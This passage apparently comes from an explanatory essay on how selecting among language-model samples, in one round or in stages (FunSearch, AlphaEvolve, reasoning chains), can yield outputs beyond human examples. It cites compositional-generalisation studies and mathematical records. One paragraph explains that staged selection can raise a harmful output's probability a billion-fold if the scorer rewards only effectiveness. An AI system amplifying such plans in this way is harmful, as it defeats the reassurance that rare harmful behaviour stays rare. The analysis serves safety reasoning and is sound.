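This evidence is suggestive but thin. Nobody counted silent teachers in real transcripts. Mixtral also learned from web text, which includes blank templates and broken files, so a page of empty "Teacher:" lines may be less unusual in its training data than a silent teacher is in a classroom. The experiment consisted of three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because it had learned too little. They also say that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that the best-rewarded policies are simple.

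How far the theorem applies to neural networks is also uncertain. Mixtral minimises the same divergence as a Bayesian imitator, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But a network has one set of parameters instead of a weighted collection of programs, and it does limited computation for each token. It may not give a 20-bit alternative a weight of 2^−20. The weight could be much lower, or much higher if training left some odd behaviour in place. The theorem does show that careful reasoning from human examples would not by itself produce a prior that excludes inhuman behaviour.

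Cohen and colleagues describe an alternative imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the demonstrators would. Best-of-n over such a prior could return a given harmful behaviour at most n times as often as people show it, which would make the weaker second premise true by design. But nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues concede that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

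### Prediction can take more than imitation

So far, the extra probability has come from the model's inability to rule things out. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* concerns skill instead, and argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of its examples is a list that gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Whoever wrote the line "8051, 83, 97" only had to multiply, but predicting 83 from 8051 requires factoring, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large.

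In a related argument, Sutskever said in a 2023 interview with Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Much of what people put online, such as weather measurements, gene sequences and experimental results, records processes that no person controls. Predicting this data takes knowledge of those processes, and log loss rewards that knowledge even where the people who typed the data lacked it.

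Games between chess engines are the clearest case. Engines play far better than any person, and a great many of their games are on the web. To predict the next move in such a game well, a model has to choose moves about as good as the engine's. Training therefore pushes the prior, given the opening of an engine game, towards moves that no human would play. A defender of the second premise can reply that these games are not human data, but then the premise does not apply to models trained on them.

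Human games could also teach a model to play better than the individual players. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and the others make various mistakes, none shared by more than 10%. A model that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most likely move will play the best one. This probably explains why some of the Maia chess programs, which learned from the games of players at a single rating level, appear to play above that level. The effect disappears if most players make the same mistake.

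Critics answer that a task's difficulty is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it. One imagines rock paper scissors where each player can see the opponent's move in advance, but only in a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which is extremely hard, but a program can win a third of its games without learning to break it. Log loss also rewards rare skills very little. Knowing how to factor might save 20 nats each time the factor of a large number comes up. If that happens once in a billion tokens, the average loss falls by 0.00000002 nats per token, and a slightly better model of commas would reduce it more. A network also has limited computation for predicting a chess engine's move, while the engine may have examined millions of positions to choose it.

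Like Yudkowsky's actress, a model may have a skill that it doesn't show in ordinary samples. After a prompt that looks like a student's homework, a model that could write a flawless proof gets a lower loss by predicting the errors a typical student would make.

### Asking for a better author

The prior depends on the prompt, however, because the prompt acts as evidence about who is writing. Suppose one writer in 10,000 would solve a certain problem half the time, and the others never would. If the model mixes the writers in those proportions, a correct solution has a probability of 1 in 20,000, and it takes about 60,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. If the prompt then includes an introduction that is 1,000 times more likely to come before the rare writer's work than before anyone else's, Bayes' rule raises the rare writer's share to about 9% and the probability of a correct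 solution to about 4.5%. The same network then needs only 65 samples.

The method works only as well as the evidence in the prompt. In text from before November 2026, every claim like "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that experts have checked carefully" came before a wrong proof, a joke or a piece of fiction, so a good predictor would have continued with one of those. The header of a chess game gives better evidence, because the players' ratings correlate with the quality of the moves.

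In the same interview, Sutskever proposed asking a model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He thought a good enough model could extrapolate to the answer. Such a prompt is an unprecedented event in the theorem's sense. The data contain no writing by such a person, so they are compatible both with a continuation that is right where every expert was wrong and with one that only sounds wise. Which of the two gets more probability depends on how the network generalises.

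## Recombination and interpolation: what the tests show

Researchers study how networks generalise by asking for combinations of familiar things that the training data could not have covered. A *recombination* is an output that joins known elements in a way no earlier output did. If answers can be checked, the share of correct samples estimates the probability mass on correct answers that is available to selection.

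### More combinations than text

A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8 × 10^12 sets of five. Ten trillion tokens of training text could hold 200 billion passages of 50 tokens. Even if each passage illustrated a different set, they would cover only about 2% of the sets. A model that can illustrate nearly any five of the skills together on request must have learned to combine them, because its training text can't have included most of the combinations.

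Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned this count into a test. They listed 101 language skills that have Wikipedia entries, such as metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a random topic that showed several random skills at once. Five skills and a topic give about 8 billion possible requests. OpenAI's GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while three were too many for most other models. Yu and colleagues estimated, from how rare the skills and topics are in ordinary text, that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers and most of its correct six-skill answers used a combination missing from its training data.

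These results are three years old, and language models graded the answers, with people spot-checking the grades. Familiarity with the skills also mattered, since most models did much worse when Yu and colleagues dropped 17 skills that are common in web text. *Skill-Mix* is good evidence that a model gives probability to combinations it has never read, but a person could have written any of the answers. Yu and colleagues could write four-skill answers themselves, taking over seven minutes for each.

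Newer tests use problems with one right answer. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains problems together, so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. Models trained only on ordinary problems solved 40% to 70% of three-problem chains, averaged over eight attempts. Adding two-problem chains to the training raised the solve rate on three-problem chains from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. At those rates, a handful of samples usually includes a correct answer.

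### When one idea brings the others

The probability that a model samples a correct combination of ideas depends on whether those ideas tend to occur together, not just on how many combinations exist. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and each appears in 1% of a model's attempts. If they appear independently, one attempt in 10^10 contains all five. But if the first idea raises the chance of each of the others to 50%, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5^4, or about 6 × 10^−4.

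| Chance of each other idea, given the first | Mass of all five together | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |
| 10% | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | 4,800 |
| 90% | 1 in 152 | 455 |

In every row, each idea can still appear in 1% of attempts overall if it is rarer in the attempts that lack the first idea. Measuring how often the model uses each idea separately therefore would not distinguish a search that needs few attempts from a hopeless one.

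The probability mass therefore depends on which ideas the model has learned to connect. Training text supplies those connections for a known proof, but no text joins all five ideas of a new one, so the model has to link them using something more general, such as a habit of looking for a lemma that proves the missing step.

### New pictures from old patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) presents a theory that predicts individual outputs of image models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. With a finite training set, the ideal way to take each step is to calculate how likely the noisy picture is to have come from each training image, and to move towards all of them in proportion to those probabilities. As the picture gets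 closer to one training image, that image becomes more probable and has more influence on the next step, so the process always ends at an exact copy. A diffusion model that achieved its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its data, which is the puzzle the paper starts from.

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, can't do the ideal calculation. Each pixel's update depends only on a small neighbourhood around it, which Kamb and Ganguli call locality. The network also treats a patch the same way wherever it sits in the picture, which they call equivariance. They derived the best calculation possible under both limits. It estimates separately for each pixel which training patch, from anywhere in any training image, the neighbourhood came from. Distant parts of the picture can match patches independently of each other, but overlapping patches have to agree.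 The result is a mosaic of training patches, and the number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the picture. If a picture had 16 regions and ten patches fitted each, there would be 10^16 possible pictures. Equivariance without locality would allow only shifted copies of training images.

The theory has one adjustable setting, the size of the neighbourhood at each step. Given the same starting noise, its pictures matched those of trained convolutional networks on four standard sets of small images, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 is a perfect match). A later paper, *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), also describes the agreement as close for individual samples. For networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other, r² fell to 0.77 on one image set. Language models also rely on attention,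 so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

The analogy is still useful. Kamb and Ganguli's networks produce new pictures because their design stops them from copying, and the same limits explain the well-known mistake of drawing the wrong number of arms. Late in the process, the neighbourhood used to compute each patch is too small to show how many arms there are, so every patch of an arm can look right even when the total is wrong.

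### Samples that fall between the examples

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied such mistakes in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, using data whose true distribution they knew exactly. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A number near 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so the true distribution practically never produces one. Yet a small fraction of the 100 million samples they drew from the model were near 1.5.

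Aithal and colleagues call it *mode interpolation* when a model produces samples that fall between clusters, or modes, in its training data. It became rarer with more training data and when they moved the third cluster away to 4. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a square grid, the stray samples fell only between nearest neighbours. They attribute the effect to smoothing. Between two clusters, the direction in which the model should move a sample flips abruptly, but the network learns a gradual change, and some samples get stuck in the middle.

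Similar mistakes appeared in pictures. Each image in one dataset had three columns, where a triangle could appear only in the first, a square only in the second and a pentagon only in the third, each with probability 50%. The model trained on these images sometimes drew two copies of the same shape in one image. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, drew hands with extra or missing fingers.

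So a model can give probability to samples that fall between its examples, but whether those samples are valid depends on the subject. Interpolating between two chairs of different heights gives another chair, while interpolating between two hand positions can give a hand with the wrong number of fingers. In text, combining one paper's author with another's title can produce a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

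Recombinations tend to be valid when each join can be checked locally. For example, two patches of wallpaper that match along their shared edge form a larger piece of wallpaper. Recombinations tend to fail when validity depends on the whole, as with the number of fingers on a hand or a rule that each picture contains one triangle. Proofs combine local and global requirements, because a checker can judge each step separately, but the steps together must reach the theorem.

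As with hallucinated proofs, a search can make up for invalid samples by drawing more, provided the scorer recognises them. Recognising them can take little compute. Aithal and colleagues noticed that samples that end up in a gap fluctuate unusually strongly in the last steps of noise removal. On their artificial datasets, a filter based on this removed over 95% of the invalid samples and kept 96% of the valid ones.

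### Skills learned apart

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each of Boden's three kinds of creativity separately in mathematics. Its 40 templates generate problems in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic puzzles, and programs compute the answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on sets of 1,000 problems, then tested it on problems of a different kind.

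| Test | Training problems | Test problems | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Easy ones of one type | Harder ones of the same type | +53 points on logic puzzles, +8 in geometry |
| Compositional | Two skills, practised separately | Ones that need both together | Mostly +6 points or less |
| Transformative | Ones that a familiar tactic solves | Similar ones that defeat the tactic | Scores stayed near zero in most cases |

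One compositional test combined finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers with finding the roots of polynomials. Its problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. (The answer is x^2 + 1.) Practice on the separate skills did not improve the score. Scores on the two best pairs of skills rose by 7.5 and 15 points, and the gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in the pair with a similar one.

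In a transformative test, the model practised solving polynomial equations by trying the possible fractions one by one. It was then given x^5 + 10x^3 + 20x − 4 = 0, where that method fails. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into a quadratic in t^5, and the solution is the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4. Reinforcement learning almost never led the model to such a change of tactic. On one matrix problem, the model solved 70% of the unconventional versions before training and about 40% afterwards, so the original prior already gave the better approach substantial probability and training reduced it.

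Sun and colleagues also ran four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on increasingly difficult problems. Scores fell towards zero, and on a puzzle about distributing letters, 32 attempts per question no longer helped at the sixth level of difficulty. They speculate that further attempts would not help either, but this goes well beyond the data. Thirty-two failures on a question are compatible with a success rate of up to 9%, and the dice puzzles had looked almost as hopeless after a few samples.

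### From f and g to f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models learn to combine skills when the training rewards combining. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, what each function does by training it on correct worked answers with the definitions removed. After that the model saw only the names, so it could solve a nested problem such as func_2(func_16(x)) only if it remembered both functions and applied them in the right order.

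Yuan and colleagues then split the functions into two groups, trained copies of the model on problems from one group, and tested them on the other.

| Second stage of training | Two functions nested | Three functions nested |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | 2.6% at best |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

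The copy in the first row got about 90% of single functions right. If applying functions in sequence had been no harder than applying them separately, it would have solved about 0.9^3, or 73%, of the three-function problems. Instead, it ignored the nesting in over half of its answers and misread it in more than a third. After practice on pairs, the most common failure was a slip in applying a single function, which is the kind of mistake a model makes when it has parsed the problem correctly.

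The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown and then practised nesting string functions solved 35% of three-number problems, compared with 17% without the nesting practice. Nesting practice did not help a model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics.

This would explain the weak compositional results in *OMEGA*, where the model practised skills only separately. Both studies found that a model can know the parts and still give very little probability to combining them. Neither shows how much of the ability to combine skills Llama already had. Nested function calls are common in published code, and Llama's training data probably included millions of them.

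### What later tests confirm

Several newer experiments address that doubt. In the cleanest, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch so that they knew everything it had been trained on. They used an artificial language of 20 symbols, with rules that expand a symbol into a string, such as b into dff, or shorten the string back to the symbol. The training text contained only chains of single steps.

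The network then had to shorten a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. Step-by-step solutions to the harder problems did not fit, so the network needed shortcuts. For example, if ae shortens to c and bc shortens to a, then bae can go straight to a. On the two hardest groups, with 16 problems each, the network failed all 1,024 attempts at every problem, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 5,000. Later, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final symbol made valid shortcuts common.

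Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the training text. Networks developed shortcuts when the text contained long runs of shortening steps. When a control text had as many shortening steps but in shorter runs, the shortcuts mostly did not appear. This matches the example of the five ideas, where the links between the ideas matter rather than their separate frequencies.

In this experiment, the counterpart of samples that fall between the examples was a rewrite that resembled the rules but broke them. An answer containing one could still pass, because the checker looked only at the final symbol. A network trained by imitating its own successful answers picked up many of these false shortcuts, because it copied everything in any answer that ended correctly. Reinforcement learning kept them rare because it also compared successes with failures on the same problem.

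Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a general language model, to simplify logic circuits. The trained model also replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X in seven of nine cases where doing so was useful. It had never been shown this simplification, and training never required it, but the rule is closely related to ones it had practised.

Other results limit the claim. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the earlier training had included some two-part examples, even though the model already had each separate skill. The paper notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that practising single skills may not be enough, but that practising combined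 tasks also improves the single skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could solve larger problems and use arrangements of operations they had not practised, but stayed weak on arrangements nested on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

These experiments show that a few examples of combining, or text in which steps follow one another, can raise the probability a model gives to new combinations from negligible to substantial. But the shape of the combination still matters, and none of the experiments gives a way to predict which shapes will be hard for a model.

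Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) say in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that even frontier models remain unreliable at solving unseen problems by composing familiar ones. One way around this weakness is to let ordinary code do the combining. They use a harness, a program that stores a long input outside the model and lets the model write code that sends pieces of it to fresh copies of the model. Each copy sees a short, familiar kind of question, even if the whole task is new. After training only on short tasks, the system handled versions 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without the harness often scored higher on the short tasks but did worse on the long ones.

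### Whether new kinds of idea stay rare

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that selection will find anything deeply new. Scores on the transformative tests in *OMEGA* stayed near zero. Later successes mostly recombine parts that the experimenters supplied, and Abdulsalam and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning does not invent "from nothing". Mathematicians disagree or don't yet know whether the 2026 proofs contain a new kind of idea.

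The evidence for the sceptic is weaker than it looks, though. The transformative results come from models with 7 billion parameters and 1,000 training problems, so they are weak evidence about systems hundreds of times more expensive. A model that scores zero on a limited number of samples may also still give correct solutions some probability. The matrix problems show that a prior can contain the unconventional approach before the model is trained on the conventional one.

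Such tests also can't measure whether a model can reach an idea new to history, because Sun and colleagues had to know the tactic that works in order to write a problem that defeats the familiar one. The substitution for the fifth-degree equation dates from the eighteenth century, and a large model has probably read about it. The test therefore measures whether a model switches to a known method without a hint, which Boden would call an idea new to the person who has it.

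Open problems avoid this difficulty, but only experts can judge afterwards whether a solution contains a new kind of idea. Until they do, we can't support the claim that transformative novelty is rare in models with a measured rate. Nobody has measured the rate for people either, although writers on creativity keep returning to the same few examples, which suggests that it is very low.

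## Selecting in stages instead of all at once

A deeply new solution may have almost no probability under the prior, but that only rules out searches that sample whole solutions at once. Staged selection instead keeps the most promising partial solutions, then samples continuations or revisions of them in each new round.

### A ten-step solution

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and at each step the model picks the right continuation 1% of the time. If the model samples whole solutions, each one is correct with probability 0.01^10, or 10^−20, so it would need about 3 × 10^20 samples for a 95% chance of finding a correct one.

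With a reliable check after each step, the search can draw first steps until one passes, which takes 100 samples on average, and then draw second steps that continue from it. All ten steps take about 1,000 samples on average, and fewer than 1,600 in 95% of searches. Staging saves samples because the number needed for each step is added instead of multiplied. If the steps have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the staged search needs about 1/p1 + 1/p2 + ... samples, while the one-shot search needs about 1/(p1 × p2 × ...).

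The same arithmetic makes the task feasible for the typist who strikes 27 keys at random. If someone confirms each correct letter before the typist moves on, the 28-character line from *Hamlet* takes 28 × 27 = 756 keystrokes on average. Richard Dawkins used this line in the 1980s to explain how natural selection accumulates small changes. But whoever confirms the letters must already know the line, so the typist cannot discover anything this way. A search for something new needs a check that can rate partial work without knowing the finished solution.

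### How far staging can raise a probability

Best-of-n raises the probability of any output at most n-fold. Selecting among n options at each of T steps can therefore raise the probability of a path by a factor of up to n^T, using n × T samples. The table compares different ways of dividing 1,000 samples.

| Stages | Options per stage | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000-fold |
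| 2 | 500 | 250,000-fold |
| 10 | 100 | 10^20-fold |
| 100 | 10 | 10^100-fold |

These are upper limits. In the ten-step example, 100 options include a right step only 63% of the time, so the probability that all ten stages succeed is about 1%, which is still a 10^18-fold increase. With 500 options per stage, or 5,000 samples in all, the probability rises to 94%.

Selecting in stages also weakens the reassurance that the best-of-n limit gave about harmful outputs. Three stages of 1,000 options each can raise an output's probability up to a billion-fold, so even a prior probability of one in a billion no longer guarantees that a harmful output stays unlikely. The scorer would have to favour each part of the harmful plan, which could happen if it rewards only effectiveness.

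### When staging fails

A scorer for partial work is often hard to build. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps don't help prove the theorem, and the checker can't identify the ones that do.

Selecting on a misleading partial score can be worse than not selecting. Suppose that at some step the right option has probability 1%, and a dead end with probability 20% gets a higher score. A search that samples 100 options will almost always find the dead end and choose it. Without selection, the model would take the right path about once in 100 attempts.

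Errors in the check also compound. If the check in the ten-step example wrongly passes one wrong step in 1,000, about 91% of accepted steps are right, but all ten are right only 39% of the time. A reliable check of the whole solution would catch the failures, but the search would need about 2,300 samples instead of 1,000. That increase is modest, but it grows quickly with the number of steps and the error rate.

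Even when selection works in stages, the hardest step limits the search. If nine steps have probability 1% and one has probability 10^−9, the nine together take about 900 samples and the last takes about a billion, which would cost $10 million at one cent each. A scorer that gives credit for partial progress might split the rare step into easier parts. But if the step is a single idea with no useful intermediate steps, the search needs a prompt or a model that makes the idea more likely.

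### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, was an early demonstration that staged selection with a language model could improve on the best known answer to an open mathematical problem. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its search for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to zero when arithmetic wraps from 2 back to 0. With eight coordinates, there are 6,561 points to choose from. The largest such cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). Checking every set of 512 points would mean going through about 10^779 possibilities, according to *X-evolve* (2025).

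The search ran as a loop.

1. The researchers wrote a short program that builds a cap set by adding points in order of priority and skipping any point that would break the rule. The language model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. The initial function gave every point the same priority.
2. The system ran each new function and used the size of the resulting cap set as its score. It discarded functions that crashed or took too long.
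3. It chose two earlier functions, favouring high scores and short code, and labelled them version 0 and version 1 in order of score. It then asked the model to write version 2.
4. The new function went into the pool, and the loop began again.

This set-up avoids two of the difficulties above. Any priority function that runs produces a valid cap set, so partial progress always has a score, and that score is the set's size instead of a pass or fail. To avoid dead ends, the system kept several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it deleted the worse half of the populations and restarted each from the best function in a surviving one.

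Putting winners into the prompt changes what the model is likely to write without changing its weights. Given only the initial prompt, the model is very unlikely to write a sophisticated priority function. When the prompt shows two good functions and asks for the next version, small improvements on them may be fairly common.

The results took on the order of a million samples from Codey, a Google model for writing code. Even with staged search, only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points. At that rate, someone repeating the experiment would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of success.

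FunSearch also improved a lower bound on the cap set capacity, which measures how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of coordinates increases. A first search raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then carried out a stage themselves by noticing a symmetry in the winning program and restricting the next search to symmetric solutions. That search reached 2.2202. *X-evolve* later reached 2.2203, but the best known upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

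Searching for programs that generate cap sets, instead of for the cap sets themselves, also helped. One of the record constructions behind these bounds is a list of 237,984 vectors with 24 entries each, or about 5.7 million digits, but the program that generates it is a few lines long. A model could have a reasonable chance of writing the program and essentially no chance of writing out the list.

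### What the language model contributed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model used little of the problem's context. They see the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs that sometimes contained an interesting idea and usually improved only slightly on the programs in the prompt. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) similarly describes the method as a form of enumerative search, in which a general procedure proposes and tests candidates.

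The prior still matters. According to the same paper, the FunSearch team could not find the same constructions for the capacity bound with a SAT solver (a standard program for logical constraints), with evolution by random mutations, or with a different language model. Random edits usually break a program, whereas a model trained on human code mostly proposes edits that run and make some sense, so useful steps are far less rare. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that their results did not depend much on which model they used, as long as it had learned from enough code.

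FunSearch also improved a rule for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. The search started from best fit, a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. On simulated lists of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The new rule is easy to understand. It follows best fit only when the item fills the bin almost completely, and otherwise usually picks a bin that will have more space left.

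### AlphaEvolve and 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, edits whole programs up to hundreds of lines long. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) say in *AlphaEvolve* that it needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch used millions. Its best-known result concerns matrix multiplication.

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for 4×4 matrices. Methods like Strassen's also work when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, so saving one multiplication reduces the work each time the blocks are subdivided. With 48 multiplications instead of 49, the number of operations for n×n matrices grows as about n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

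A method with 48 multiplications consists of 2,304 coefficients. In AlphaEvolve, the language model wrote a program that searched for these coefficients numerically, instead of generating them itself. It started from a standard program that adjusts the coefficients in small steps to reduce the error. The prior therefore only had to give enough probability to a program that could find the method.

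The scorer ran each program from many random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications the program reached, along with the share of starting points that reached that number. Two programs that both get stuck at 49 can differ in that share, so the search has something to improve before it reaches 48.

The winning program came after 15 successive edits, which included switching to a different optimiser, adding random noise, and penalising coefficients far from whole numbers or halves. If each edit had a 1% chance of appearing in a sample, the probability of getting all 15 at once would be 10^−30, but a search that selected after each edit would need only about 1,500 samples. The 1% is a guess, but the calculation shows how a few thousand samples could be enough.

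Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve without evolution, giving the model the same starting program every time. With equal computing budgets and three runs per setting, this version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. This is the most direct evidence here that staging helps, because the model and the scorer stayed the same.

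According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the record in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres around a central sphere, one more than the previous record.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis is impressed by the fall from millions of samples to thousands and would like to know its cause. A better model is probably part of the cause. In a staged search, making every useful edit ten times as probable cuts the number of samples about tenfold, and AlphaEvolve did worse in tests when it used only a small model. But AlphaEvolve also had richer prompts and could edit more of the program, so the model was not the only change.

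Davis also criticises DeepMind for publishing neither the cost of the successes nor the problems on which AlphaEvolve found no improvement.

### How new the method was

DeepMind presented the result as the first improvement on Strassen's method for 4×4 complex matrices in 56 years, but methods with fewer than Strassen's 49 multiplications already existed. Three years before AlphaEvolve, the blog cp4space (2022) described a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd that uses 48. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* cites one that Abraham Waksman published in 1970, which uses 46.

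These methods assume that the order of multiplication doesn't matter, which is true of ordinary and complex numbers but not of blocks of a larger matrix. Nobody can therefore apply them repeatedly as they can Strassen's, which Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For a single pair of 4×4 complex matrices, people could beat AlphaEvolve's count decades earlier, so its claim to novelty depends on repeated use.

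Even there, the claim may be weaker than it sounds. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. An earlier DeepMind system had also reached 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

Davis objected that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real. Each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the true count for real matrices could be anywhere from 50 to 144. Dumas and two colleagues have since answered this by finding a change of coordinates that turns the method into one with only rational coefficients, so real matrices need just 48 real multiplications. In effect, they carried out the next stage, starting from AlphaEvolve's method.

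*Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that any model trained after FunSearch's publication may have FunSearch's record-breaking program in its training data. A newer system that finds 512 points again might be reproducing that program from its training data.

### Successors in 2026

Staged search has become cheaper and simpler. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) keeps only the best program so far and calls the model once per round to improve it. It reports spending $28 to break ten records on Packomania, an online list of the best known circle packings. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

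In March 2026 AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*. The old bounds had stood for 6 to 20 years. One of the five, R(4, 13), is the smallest number of guests that guarantees a party has either four people who all know one another or 13 who are all strangers, and its lower bound went from 138 to 139. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar method to grids of zeros and ones that must avoid certain patterns.

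A broken record doesn't always mean that the problem was beyond ordinary methods. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) notes that commercial optimisation software, with no language model, has set records on several of the geometry problems these systems work on. Some records may have stood mainly because few people had tried to beat them. *ImprovEvolve* combines staged search with a classical optimisation technique, and matches or beats the commercial software after small human adjustments.

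People also do much of the work of making partial scores reliable. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until it guided the system towards valid solutions. Counting only the model's samples therefore understates the effort a search takes.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because they saw no way to give an unfinished proof an informative enough score. Systems have since made progress there. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* reports that in May 2026 DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about integer sequences. Its language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked every logical step. The 2.5% success rate on the Erdős problems suggests that the difficulty has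 eased but not gone away.

### Stages inside a single answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It may try an approach, find a mistake, go back and try something else. It samples each new attempt from the prior, conditioned on everything written so far, including the failed attempts, so one output can contain a staged search.

A model that has a 10% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and never checks its work, gets all ten right with probability 10^−10. If it recognises every wrong step and tries again, it needs about 100 attempts in total. At 50 tokens per attempt, that is 5,000 tokens, well within the length of ordinary reasoning chains. With a 1% chance per step, it would need about 50,000 tokens, more than the 32,768-token limit Wu and colleagues set in their tests.

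In this kind of search the model scores its own steps, and it can approve a wrong one. Suppose it approves 1 in 20 wrong steps and never rejects a right one. Then about 69% of the steps it keeps are right, and all ten steps in a chain are right about 2% of the time. That is low for a single answer but over 200 million times higher than 10^−10. With a reliable check of the final answer, about 120 such chains would give a 95% chance of at least one fully correct chain.

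A single sample from a reasoning model may already include a lot of selection. Even if the model solves a problem on its first attempt, it might have been unlikely to answer correctly without the working.

### Whether this is still sampling from the prior

Staged selection only samples from the prior, so it can't produce an output to which the prior assigns zero probability. This limit applies to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which used models whose weights stayed fixed during the search, but it rules out very few outputs.

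The objection is much weaker as a claim about reach, because a model has a different prior for every prompt. A search that puts its winners into the next prompt changes the prior each round. The same network might give the final program a probability of 10^−30 after the first prompt and 1% after the last, and only the second figure determines how many samples the last round needs.

This also undermines the weaker argument that selection can't leave the human range. Most of AlphaEvolve's edits to the matrix program were ordinary machine learning techniques, such as adding noise, and many programmers could have suggested any one of them. A model that proposed only human-like edits could still, after 15 rounds of selection, arrive at a program that nobody would have written in one go, and that program might be outside the human range even though every sample was inside it.

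People also work in stages, so a team with enough time might have reached the same program. But the search can run thousands of rounds without a break, so it can reach in days what might take people years, even if each of its steps is no better than theirs.

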